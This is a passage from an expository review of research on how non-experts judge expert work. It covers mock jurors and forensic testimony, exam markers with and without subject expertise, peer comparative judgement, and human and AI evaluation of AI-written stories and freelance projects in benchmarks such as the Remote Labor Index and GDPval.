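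The result for the court's expert suggests that neutrality may not help, which is consistent with Brekke and colleagues' finding that jurors responded less to the content of neutral testimony. Perhaps jurors assume that a court wouldn't bring in a memory expert unless something was wrong with the identification, and so treat the expert's presence, rather than the testimony, as a reason to doubt it.

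Opposing experts don't always help jurors judge the quality of research either. In 2008, psychologists at Florida International University published an experiment in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard testimony in reply, or one who specifically criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors who heard an opposing expert became sceptical of all the expert testimony and convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid and whether or not the prosecution expert discussed its methods.

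Jurors may have found the lesson easier to apply in Penrod and Cutler's trials. Once someone has explained that disguises make faces harder to recognise, a juror only has to remember whether the robber wore one. To use a criticism of research methods, a juror has to work out whether the criticism is fair and how much it weakens the research. A reader faces a similar difficulty when they see that a translation differs from the reference but can't tell whether the difference is an error. This explanation is uncertain because one experiment used a videotaped trial and the other a written transcript.

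Some experiments that seem to favour opposing experts can't show whether those experts help jurors tell valid testimony from invalid. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a prosecution expert gave invalid testimony about a hair comparison. More jurors acquitted when a defence expert explained its limitations, while instructions from the judge again had no effect. Acquittal was the better outcome in that trial, but the hair testimony was always invalid, so jurors who had merely lost faith in experts would have acquitted too.

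### A video about proper testimony

The closest parallel in this research to having an expert's answer is a short video that teaches jurors what proper forensic testimony sounds like. LaBat and colleagues describe the case for it in *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* (2023). At the 1976 murder trial of Ledura Watkins, an expert testified that a hair from the scene was similar to Watkins's. The expert claimed "reasonable scientific certainty" and said he had done thousands of hair analyses without ever being wrong. The hair was the only physical evidence. Watkins was innocent and spent more than 41 years in prison.

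In 2018, the US Department of Justice approved guidelines for forensic testimony that name five kinds of statement experts should not make. One is the claim that an examination is perfect because the examiner has done so many. A video for jurors, about four and a half minutes long, explains how examiners analyse fingerprints, shoe prints and tyre marks, how they might testify, and which kinds of statement are appropriate. The video gives jurors a rubric to apply to testimony they haven't heard yet, much as exam markers apply a mark scheme after training.

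In the first test, participants read a case summary and then rated five pieces of testimony that all broke the guidelines. Those who had watched the video rated both the testimony and the expert lower. LaBat and colleagues took this as a sign that the viewers had recognised the violations. But the test included no proper testimony for comparison, so viewers who had become suspicious of forensic science in general would also have given lower ratings.

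The second test included good testimony. LaBat's team recruited 641 adults eligible for jury service, who watched a 45-minute mock trial. In one version, a print examiner followed the guidelines, and in the other the examiner broke three of them. Some participants watched the video before the trial, some received special instructions after it, some had both and some had neither. A separate control group saw a trial with no forensic evidence.

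Without the video, people rated both examiners highly and about equally, but with it they rated the improper examiner lower than the proper one. The table shows the gap in standard deviations, with the 95% confidence interval.

| Rating by people who watched the video | Improper compared with proper testimony | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's credibility | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.27 |
| Expert's trustworthiness | −0.67 | −0.92 to −0.42 |
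| Expert's knowledge | −0.54 | −0.80 to −0.29 |
| How convincing the testimony was | −0.41 | −0.66 to −0.16 |
| Validity of the testimony | −0.60 | −0.86 to −0.35 |
| Quality of presentation | −0.51 | −0.76 to −0.25 |

Among people who hadn't watched the video, the gaps ranged from −0.07 to 0.11. The video therefore produced sensitivity, which neither the judge's instructions nor the court's expert did in Penrod and Cutler's experiments. People who hadn't seen it already rated both kinds of testimony highly, so most of the viewers' gap probably came from lower ratings of the improper testimony. LaBat and colleagues report no general distrust of print evidence among viewers, and ratings of the prints didn't change.

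The gaps are moderate. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, sorting the testimony into proper and improper by a single juror's rating would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.58 to 0.63, slightly better than the 0.5 that untrained jurors' ratings would give. Twelve jurors who discussed the testimony might do better.

Neither the video nor the special instructions affected verdicts. Jurors thought less of the examiner who broke the guidelines, but they didn't discount the prints. This may have been reasonable, since an examiner can overstate a correct match. They may also have learned to recognise bad phrasing without learning how much less the evidence proves when an examiner uses it. The guidelines cover what examiners say, so a juror who knows them still can't check whether two prints match. An incompetent examiner who learned to avoid the five statements would pass the test,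 just as a faulty translation can pass by imitating the style of a reference.

### What expert reports leave out

A juror who knows what to look for still needs the expert to provide it. Martire and van Golde checked whether experts did so in one Australian murder prosecution, which ended in a conviction in 2013. Eleven experts contributed ten written reports and eight sets of oral testimony, all for the police or prosecution, and the defence called no experts. The two researchers separately coded whether each expert had given any information on eight questions that a rational evaluation would need to answer. They agreed on 84% of the classifications for the reports and 78% for the testimony, and settled the rest by discussion.

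| Question | Experts who gave any relevant information (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Does the field have a sound basis for such opinions? | 9 |
| Does the expert have training or experience in the field? | 10 |
| Does the expert have training or experience in this specific task? | 10 |
| Does the expert perform the task accurately and reliably? | 3 |
| Is the opinion clear, with the necessary qualifications? | 11 |
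| What evidence supports it? | 11 |
| Do other experts agree? | 1 |
| Is the expert honest, careful and objective? | 9 |

Even the high figures make the reports look more informative than they were, because any relevant statement counted. Nine of the eleven experts said something about the basis of their field, but this was usually a definition or a general explanation, and only one gave information about whether the methods were valid. All eleven stated at least one conclusion as a plain fact, and ten also used vague expressions such as "consistent with" or "similar". Only one, a biologist, put a number on the strength of the evidence, reporting that a DNA profile was about 760 million times more likely under one explanation than another.

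Most of these gaps would not have breached the usual standards for forensic reports, which require the examiner's details, the items examined, the methods and the results. Nine of the ten experts who left at least one of the eight questions unanswered would still have complied. Martire and van Golde suggest standard templates that prompt experts for the missing information, since jurors can hardly be expected to know what to ask for.

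One case can't show how common the omissions are, and this one is more than a decade old. Seven days of the trial transcript were also missing, including part of the bloodstain expert's evidence. The audit doesn't show whether the experts were right. But a layperson could use answers to the two least-answered questions, which were about accuracy and agreement. Younan and Martire describe an earlier experiment in which jury-eligible people read eight statements about an expert who identified people by the way they walk. The expert's track record, impartiality and agreement with other experts influenced participants particularly strongly.

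In the murder trial, for example, the bloodstain expert had to classify stains in front of the court during cross-examination, and then conceded that some of the earlier classifications in the case were wrong. A juror can understand that concession without any training in bloodstains.

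## Exam markers without subject expertise

Exam marking is a better test than jury service of how well non-experts can judge with expert help. Exam boards train markers first, and each marker reads many answers to the same questions, whereas jurors hear one case with brief training at most. Boards in England mostly hire teachers as markers, but shortages have led them to consider graduates who have never taught. Researchers have compared these graduates with experienced examiners who used the same materials.

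### What boards give their markers

A model answer shows what earns full marks, but most candidates write something else, so markers also need a mark scheme. In a physics question printed alongside *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009), candidates calculate the energy that three lamps use in 12 hours. The right answer is 0.65 kilowatt hours. The scheme also gives some credit for 0.22, the result of forgetting that there are three lamps, and allows for mistakes carried forward from an earlier part. A marker with only the model answer would have to work out these mistakes unaided, which requires some knowledge of physics.

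Markers may also receive scripts already marked by the principal examiner, the senior examiner in charge of the paper. These show how weak an answer can be and still earn the mark, which a mark scheme can only describe and a perfect answer can't show. New markers then mark a practice batch, usually discuss it at a meeting, and send some of their first marked scripts to a team leader, who must be satisfied with the marking before they continue. This feedback shows markers which answers they have misread. Without it, someone working from a model answer might repeat the same misreading on every script.

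During marking, boards check markers' work with hidden scripts called seeds. Senior examiners mark the seeds in advance, and the board places them at random intervals among each marker's scripts (Benton, 2019, *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*). Seeds mainly help the board find and stop markers who have drifted from the standard. They are less useful for detecting problems with unusual answers, because boards rarely choose very difficult scripts as seeds, according to *Marking consistency studies*, a report by Holmes, Morin and colleagues from Ofqual, the exam regulator.

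Written examples may train markers nearly as well as a meeting. Suto and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 29 experienced biology examiners marked scripts before and after different kinds of training. In a group that had a meeting and personal feedback, agreement with the lead examiner's marks rose from 74% of answers to 80%. In another group, which had only copies of scripts marked by the lead examiner with notes explaining each mark, it rose from 74% to 77%. The difference between the groups was not significant, but with so few examiners in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage from the meeting and feedback. There was also no untrained group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was just practice.

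### One format, two questions

In a biology question also printed alongside Suto and colleagues' article, candidates had to name three structures found in root cells but not in bacteria. The table shows part of its mark scheme beside one invented in the same format for an essay on whether the Treaty of Versailles was the main cause of the Second World War.

| | Biology question | History essay (invented) |
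|---|---|---|
| One mark each, up to three | Nucleus; mitochondria; large vacuole; cell wall made of cellulose | A relevant link between the treaty and the war; accurate evidence for it; a comparison with another cause |
| Reject | "Cell wall" with no further detail | Assertion without support |

Suppose an exam asks for cell structures that bacteria don't have, and a candidate answers "nucleus, mitochondria, cell wall". A marker who remembers no biology can award two marks. They don't need to know that bacteria have cell walls, because whoever wrote the mark scheme expected that mistake. They would get stuck if the candidate wrote "amyloplasts" (starch-storing structures in plant cells), which is correct but not listed in the scheme. But that won't happen often, and the marker can look the word up or ask a team leader.

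In the history essay, a candidate writes that Germany had effectively stopped paying reparations in 1932, before Hitler took power, so anger at the treaty can't have been enough to cause a war. The marker can look up the date, but will find it harder to judge whether the sentence compares the treaty with another cause or only casts doubt on the treaty as a cause, and whether the end of the payments is much evidence about the anger. The marker could give or withhold the mark without contradicting the scheme. Almost every script will require this kind of decision, since candidates argue in different ways. Marked scripts would help by showing what the principal examiner has accepted as a comparison, but the marker would still have to decide whether a new argument is similar enough.

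### Newcomers against experienced examiners

In each of maths and physics, Suto and colleagues also compared six experienced examiners with six graduates who had a relevant degree but had never taught or marked. The questions came from GCSE papers, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Everyone marked 15 answers to each question, met with the principal examiner for five or six hours, and then marked another 50.

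The researchers called a question simple if the marker only had to match the answer to the mark scheme or scan it for a short item, and complex if the marker also had to evaluate or work out what the candidate had written. The table shows how often markers gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner.

| | Experienced, before meeting | Graduates, before meeting | Experienced, after | Graduates, after |
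|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, simple | 95% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Maths, complex | 88% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Physics, simple | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Physics, complex | 76% | 67% | 79% | 77% |

Before the meeting, the graduates were nine points behind on complex questions in both subjects, even though they had the mark scheme. Afterwards they had almost caught up. In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, Suto and Nadas found significant differences between the two groups on only one of the 20 maths questions and two of the 13 physics questions. They also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Physics graduates who felt surer of their marking tended to be less accurate, though there were only six of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

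These graduates lacked marking experience more than expertise, since someone with a physics degree can answer GCSE physics questions. The biology study by Suto and Nádas (2008), *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, included people who knew much less. Its 42 markers, in five groups, all practised on sample answers before marking 50 answers to each of 23 questions.

| Markers | Same mark as the principal examiner |
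|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers new to marking | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People with no university education | 87% |

Markers with a biology degree were only one point more accurate than markers with a degree in another subject. Suto and Nádas found that a marker's highest level of education in any subject predicted accuracy better than biology education, teaching experience or marking experience did. They think the main skill is probably following instructions and reading the mark scheme as its author intended.

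The gap between groups was larger on the complex questions than the averages suggest. All five groups marked the 13 simple questions almost perfectly, so nearly all the disagreement came from the 10 complex ones. If every group matched the principal examiner on 99% of the simple answers, the averages imply that experienced examiners matched on about 87% of the complex answers and non-graduates on about 71%. The non-graduates had probably studied some biology at school, so people who had never studied it might do worse.

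English is a harder test of non-expert markers, because a mark scheme can't list every good piece of writing. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, had 57 people mark the same 98 pupils' national English tests, taken at about 14: 17 English graduates, 16 trainee teachers, 15 teachers who had never marked for an exam board, and nine experienced markers. All had two days of training and then feedback on a sample, including the chief marker's marks and comments on ten papers. The table shows how far each group's marks were from the chief marker's on average, as a percentage of the marks available.

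| | Graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (short answers) | 7.3% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Writing (one long piece) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Shakespeare, reading task | 11.6% | 10.2% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Shakespeare, writing task | 14.5% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 12.3% |

None of these differences between groups was significant. The groups did differ in how well they ranked the pupils, but only on the Shakespeare tasks and, as a result, on the test total. On the Shakespeare reading task, graduates' marks had an average correlation of 0.78 with the chief marker's, compared with 0.86 for experienced markers. On the Shakespeare writing task, the figures were 0.74 and 0.80. This would have made little difference to most pupils' results, since graduates and experienced markers each gave the same overall level as the chief marker about 59%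 of the time.

Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that teachers knew what to expect from pupils who had studied the play in class. According to a report quoted in Tes, an education magazine, markers of these tests didn't always know enough about Shakespeare. They regularly gave credit for technical terms that the pupil didn't seem to understand, and one marker ticked a script in which the pupil wrote that Romeo uses "Simples and Metfords", presumably meaning similes and metaphors.

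A much larger English study found a similar mixture of results. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared 97 GCSE examiners with 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. The groups were equally accurate overall, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. But the undergraduates were less consistent than the examiners, which matters to a candidate whose script only one person will mark. Some groups also had trouble marking particular questions, and the number of marks available didn't predict which questions these would be.

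These findings can support opposite conclusions about whom to hire. *Research into marking quality* (2009), from QCA, the agency that regulated exams before Ofqual, reported that an earlier version of the study had found no good reason to consider markers' backgrounds when recruiting. *Inside assessment* (2019), from the exam board AQA, says that teaching experience, examining experience and education all affect reliability.

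### Learning from twenty scored essays

Most of these markers had a day or more of training. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tested a session of about half an hour. The trainees scored 20 essays from 1 to 6 and saw the correct score immediately after each one. They could also open a scoring guide and sample essays, but spent little time on them. According to a patent on the method, *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, the trainees were 48 people from an online marketplace for small jobs, none with substantial experience of grading. Fourteen scored accurately enough to qualify, and Attali compared them with 16 raters who had been scoring such essays for at least nine months.

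Novice and experienced raters gave similar scores on average. The experienced raters' scores followed the essays' true scores more closely, with a median correlation of 0.88 against 0.77 for the novices, although this comparison slightly favours the experienced raters because the true scores included their own ratings. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the writers' results on another essay or on a test of verbal ability. The novices' scores were less closely related to essay length than the experienced raters' scores were.

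Attali's novices did well partly because only 14 of the 48 trainees qualified. The training session was also the test, so the experiment can't separate what those 14 learned from what they could already do. Other research suggests that both matter. Powers, Kubota and colleagues (1998), in *Qualifying Readers for the Online Scoring Network*, tested experienced and inexperienced readers before and after standard training and found that the training improved their accuracy. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that extra training helped essay raters more on their qualifying tests than on later check essays, which they explain by saying that the tests had already kept out weak raters. An expert who has scored a few dozen essays can therefore both teach non-experts and find the ones who can do the job.

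### When answers vary more

Marking becomes less exact for newcomers and experts alike as the range of acceptable answers widens. Holmes and colleagues had teams of examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 exam papers. In GCSE maths, the differences between the examiners' totals and the principal examiner's had a standard deviation of about 2% of the marks available. In history papers for 17-year-olds, it was between 10% and 15%. These figures exclude examiners whose marking the principal examiner thought unacceptable, who were 14 of the 59 recruited for English literature and none of the 24 recruited for maths.

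Part of this contrast comes from the number of questions on a paper. Benton uses Ofqual's data to estimate that the standard deviation of a marker's differences from the correct mark on one question is about 12% of the marks available. If differences on separate questions are independent, they partly cancel:

standard deviation for the paper ≈ 0.12 × √(sum of the squared maximum marks)

For 60 one-mark questions, this gives 0.12 × √60, or about 0.9 marks. For three essays worth 10, 20 and 30 marks, it gives 0.12 × √1,400, or about 4.5 marks. Both papers are out of 60 and the markers are equally careful on both, but the essay total is nearly five times as uncertain.

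The gap between newcomers and experts depends on more than how varied good answers can be. The long writing task in Royal-Dawson and Baird's study allowed more kinds of good answer than any physics question, yet graduates' marks were hardly further from the chief marker's than experienced markers' were. The graduates ranked pupils less well on the Shakespeare tasks, which depended more on what pupils had learned in class. In biology, where the gap was largest, the complex questions needed knowledge that some markers lacked. Non-experts seem able to judge varied answers if ordinary skills, such as reading English well, are enough to judge those the mark scheme doesn't cover.

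Royal-Dawson and Baird propose choosing markers according to the question. If the mark scheme can list practically every acceptable answer, anyone with training can mark the question. If it can't, the marker needs to know the subject, and if the question also depends heavily on a particular course, the marker should be a teacher. In *A Rasch analysis of the quality of marking of GCSE Science*, Pointer found that science markers working outside their own specialism did about as well as those within it, and thought a clear mark scheme and good training mattered most.

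Essay results need some caution, because a gap between markers is harder to see where experts disagree. If experienced markers are 12% away from the chief marker and graduates are 12.5% away, the graduates may be judging almost as well, or the chief marker's score may be too personal a standard for separating good markers from mediocre ones. Benton found a sign that the standard is imperfect. Across 724 papers, the average mark from a group of ordinary examiners predicted candidates' results in their other exams slightly better than the principal examiner's mark did. The average correlation was 0.793 for the group and 0.788 for the principal examiner in science and maths, and 0.771 and 0.744 respectively in the mostly essay-based subjects. This doesn't mean that each ordinary examiner was as good as the principal examiner, since averaging removes a lot of individual error.

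### Students comparing each other's work

Nearly all the markers discussed so far knew more than the candidates, who were mostly teenagers. Someone supervising a more capable worker doesn't have that advantage, and a mark scheme might not make up for it. For example, it might not help a 16-year-old to mark a graduate's physics. Students who mark each other's work know about as much as the people they are judging. Jones and Alcock tested such students in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, along with a group who knew much less than the students.

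Jones and Alcock used comparative judgement, in which judges see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing by itself. A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. It gives each script a score, and the chance that script A beats script B depends on the gap between their scores, *a* and *b*:

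probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Two scripts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other. If A beats B three times out of four, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is about 1.1. If B also beats C three times out of four, C is another 1.1 below, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if no judge has compared them. With many scripts, a computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. The scores show only the order of the scripts and the distances between them, so someone still has to decide which scores deserve which grades.

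First-year mathematics students took a test in which they had to describe the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function of two variables, which is discontinuous along one line. Each student then judged about 20 pairs of scripts without a mark scheme or model answer, choosing the script in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. A group of mathematics lecturers and postgraduates did the same, as did nine social science PhD students who had never studied calculus.

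Scales produced by two separate groups of experts correlated at 0.86. The experts' scale correlated at 0.77 with the students' and at 0.64 with the social scientists', which is surprisingly high given that the social scientists couldn't follow the answers. In interviews, the social scientists justified their choices by presentation, such as clear diagrams. Longer answers also tended to be better. The size of the scanned file, a crude measure of length, correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' scores and the social scientists'.

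The social scientists were also the most consistent group. They scored 0.97 on a measure of how well a group's choices fit a single scale, with a maximum of 1. The expert groups scored 0.93 and 0.89, and two groups of students scored 0.73 and 0.86. Judges can agree closely because they all rely on something easy to see, as with the readers who graded translations from Spanish. Any test of whether a model answer helps people mark mathematics they don't understand should first measure how well they mark from presentation alone.

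Pairwise comparison seems to help students judge. Jones and Wheadon (2015) report that it also worked in a secondary school, while absolute judgments gave poor results. But pairwise comparison can't supply missing knowledge, and combining judges' choices preserves a mistake that most of them share. One of the mathematics students complained that at least half the scripts they had read called the function continuous everywhere, and that the people who wrote them would be marking correct answers wrong.

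Students' own interests can also bias their judgements. In all 29 cases where the software showed students their own script beside someone else's, they chose their own. One student reportedly picked the worse script every time as a protest. Jones and Alcock suggest adjusting students' grades according to how well their choices match the final ranking. This would discourage sabotage but might also penalise a student who was right when most were wrong. A safer check would be to use scripts already ranked by experts, as Attali used scored essays.

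The students who wrote the scripts had little reason to deceive the social scientists, because the experts' judgments decided the grades. Ordinary exam candidates may bluff, but they can't keep trying different answers on the marker to find out what earns credit. If people who couldn't follow the mathematics had set the grades, students could have gained by writing more and drawing neater diagrams, and presentation would have become a worse guide to who understood the function.

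## Stories and freelance projects judged beside a professional's version

There are thousands of good ways to write a short story, so a story's resemblance to a professional's is almost no guide to its quality. But a reader can still use the professional's story as an example of how good a story should be. Researchers have tried this with short fiction, and AI developers now use the same kind of comparison to test whether AI systems can do paid freelance work.

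### A human story beside the machine's

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether paid crowd workers could tell good stories from bad ones. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, each with a forum user's story cut to at most 150 words. GPT-2, an early language model, generated another story for each prompt. Crowd workers rated the stories from 1 to 5, either one at a time or with the human and machine versions shown together. Three English teachers also rated the stories one at a time.

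The table shows the average ratings for human stories, then for GPT-2's. The first column has ranges because different workers rated the human stories on three separate days.

| | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, both stories together | Teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 v 3.94 | 3.83 v 3.82 | 4.50 v 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 v 3.82 | 3.83 v 3.39 | 4.38 v 3.73 |
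| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46–3.71 v 3.44 | 3.49 v 2.70 | 3.82 v 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 v 3.42 | 3.48 v 2.99 | 3.69 v 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time rated GPT-2's stories about the same as the human-written ones, although GPT-2's often strayed from the prompt. When workers saw both stories, they rated GPT-2's clearly lower on everything except grammar, which was fine. On average over the three days, showing both stories closed a little over half of the gap between workers' and teachers' ratings on coherence and relevance, and about 60% of it on likability.

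Karpinska and colleagues think the human story helped workers calibrate their ratings. Someone who reads only incoherent stories may become generous, and a coherent one reminds them what kind of story deserves a 5. This comparison requires little expertise, since anyone who reads the prompt can see when a story ignores it. The human story may also have made careless workers pay attention. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each task.

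Expertise was only part of the teachers' advantage. They rated all 200 human stories a week before they saw any of GPT-2's, so they already had plenty of good stories in mind. They said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, whereas most workers rated only one or two. They also thought the task would have been easier with the human story beside the machine's.

A single worker's rating of a single story remained unreliable even with both stories on screen. The workers' agreement on the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 for the teachers. Averaged over 600 ratings, the workers' scores could still show that people wrote better stories than GPT-2 did.

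### Training readers with examples

Karpinska's workers could see the human story while they judged. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed people examples only before they judged. The task was also different, because people had to say whether a person or a machine had written each story, news article or recipe.

Without training, people were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50%, no better than guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on new groups of people, using GPT-3's texts.

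| Training | All texts | Stories only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | 50% |
| Three practice texts, with answers and explanations | 55% | 57% |
| The same practice texts, each paired with one from the other source | 53% | 56% |

Only the unpaired practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, and no kind of training helped reliably with all three types of text. The examples also changed what people looked for. In a sample of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. This was a sensible change because GPT-3's mistakes were mostly in its content, but it didn't help much if people couldn't recognise those mistakes.

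A low score on this task shows that three examples are too few to teach people to spot subtle differences. It doesn't prove that people are poor judges of quality, since a machine's story can be as good as a person's. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites earlier work that found crowd workers could rate some qualities of a text, but experts were needed to rate redundancy and usefulness.

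### Trained writers and other readers

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now very old, but a more recent experiment used AI writing good enough for lay and expert readers to disagree about it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 other readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

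Some of the AI passages came from models given only a prompt with instructions and 20 sample excerpts, as the human writers were. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that Chakrabarty and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works. Readers saw only the two passages when they judged overall quality, but when they judged style they also saw the real author's passage on the same subject. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's version, calculated from the published odds ratios.

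| | Trained writers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, style (author's passage shown) | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style (author's passage shown) | 74% | 80% |

Lay readers' preferences were closer to the trained writers' on style, which both groups judged with the author's own passage in front of them, than on quality, which they judged without it. For the prompted models, the gap was 22 percentage points on style and 30 on quality. The author's passage might have helped the lay readers, but style and quality are different questions, and nobody judged style without the author's passage. Even with it, lay readers split almost evenly between the human and model passages, while the trained writers preferred the human one 71% of the time.

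The trained writers seem to have noticed features that the others missed or didn't mind. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages. The more likely it rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the trained writers liked that passage, partly because such passages contained more clichés. Lay readers didn't mark them down. Fine-tuning removed most signs of AI writing, and the detector then flagged only 3% of passages. The trained writers then preferred the AI's work too, so loyalty to fellow writers can't explain their earlier choices.

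The lay readers were a poor substitute for experts in finding out what experts would think, and giving them one passage by a great author didn't change that. It would be unfair to call them wrong, because a publisher who wants to know what people will enjoy should probably ask people like them. Even so, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

### The Remote Labor Index

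An architect's client usually has firmer requirements than a reader of fiction, but many bathroom designs would still be acceptable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI system does a freelance job at least as well as a professional did. Its 240 projects are mostly past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and include animation, architecture, product design, video games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

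Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides the result. Each evaluator reads the client's brief, studies the professional's version, and then inspects the AI's. The evaluator decides whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's or worse, and writes a justification. "Worse" means that a reasonable client would reject the work. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

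These instructions partly protect against reference bias. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work, rather than how closely it resembles the professional's. They mustn't penalise the AI for leaving out something minor that the professional also left out. For a few projects, they have a note to ignore extra features in the professional's version that weren't in the brief. Their training also covers common faults in AI work, such as nonsensical text in images.

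Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also decided against automatic grading because a judge has to open many file types and explore 3D models, videos and games.

It is unclear how expert the evaluators were. Mazeika and colleagues call them "trained workers and subject experts". Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page by the company that runs the evaluations, calls them "trained experts" and says that judging whether an architectural plan is correct takes expertise. Neither description establishes that an architect checked the floor plans.

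The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the AI work failed at launch. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Comparisons between two AI systems' work give better evidence. Evaluators chose one of the two or called it a tie, and they agreed 57% of the time, against 33% by chance. They chose opposite systems only 6% of the time.

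Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every AI deliverable that had passed. Two of the researchers then re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the professional's version. These checks should catch careless evaluators, but they are less likely to catch a fault that only a specialist would recognise, unless the researchers had the right training.

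### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best system at the launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model in its title, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

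Higher scores make the evaluators' work harder to check. Researchers can easily recheck the six of 240 projects that a system with a 2.5% rate passes, but at 41.3% they would have to recheck 99. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluation to take longer and agreement to fall as AI work improved, because the early failures were often glaring.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the evaluation with an AI judge that opens the AI's version and the professional's in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, it passed more work than people did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

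A fairly small error rate can produce such a large overestimate when most of the work is faulty. If the AI judge accepted all the GPT-5.5 work that people accepted, it needed to accept only 12% of the work they rejected to reach a score of 17.9%. A human evaluator who accepted the same share of faulty work would inflate the score just as much.

### Judges who do the job themselves

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has professionals judge work in their own occupation. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Graders see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Because they rank the professional's version with the rest instead of using it as a standard, they have to rely on their own idea of good work. Some models were still recognisable by their habits, and Grok occasionally mentioned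 its own name.

When GDPval launched, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. They were comparing work much closer in quality than the graders in the Remote Labor Index were, so their lower agreement doesn't mean they were worse graders. They agreed more often when the model was weak.

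GDPval graders also took far longer than the Remote Labor Index's evaluators. They spent an average of 109 minutes on a task when first grading it, about 27% of the time a professional needed to do the work. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours, which is less than 1%. These evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, so part of the difference is due to the AI's work being weaker. But 11 minutes is still very little time to find a subtle mistake in several days' work.

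For newer models, the AI data company Mercor lists scores of 79% to 86% on GDPval's public tasks and 58% to 65% on its own unpublished extension of them. These scores may not come from comparisons by professionals, so they may not be comparable to the 47.6%.

Work that loses to the professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at GPT-5's losing work, and the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that would be dangerous or harmful in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader preferred GPT-5's version. Because the new graders saw only losing work, they couldn't catch dangerous mistakes that the first graders had missed in GPT-5's winning work.

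### Faults a client can see

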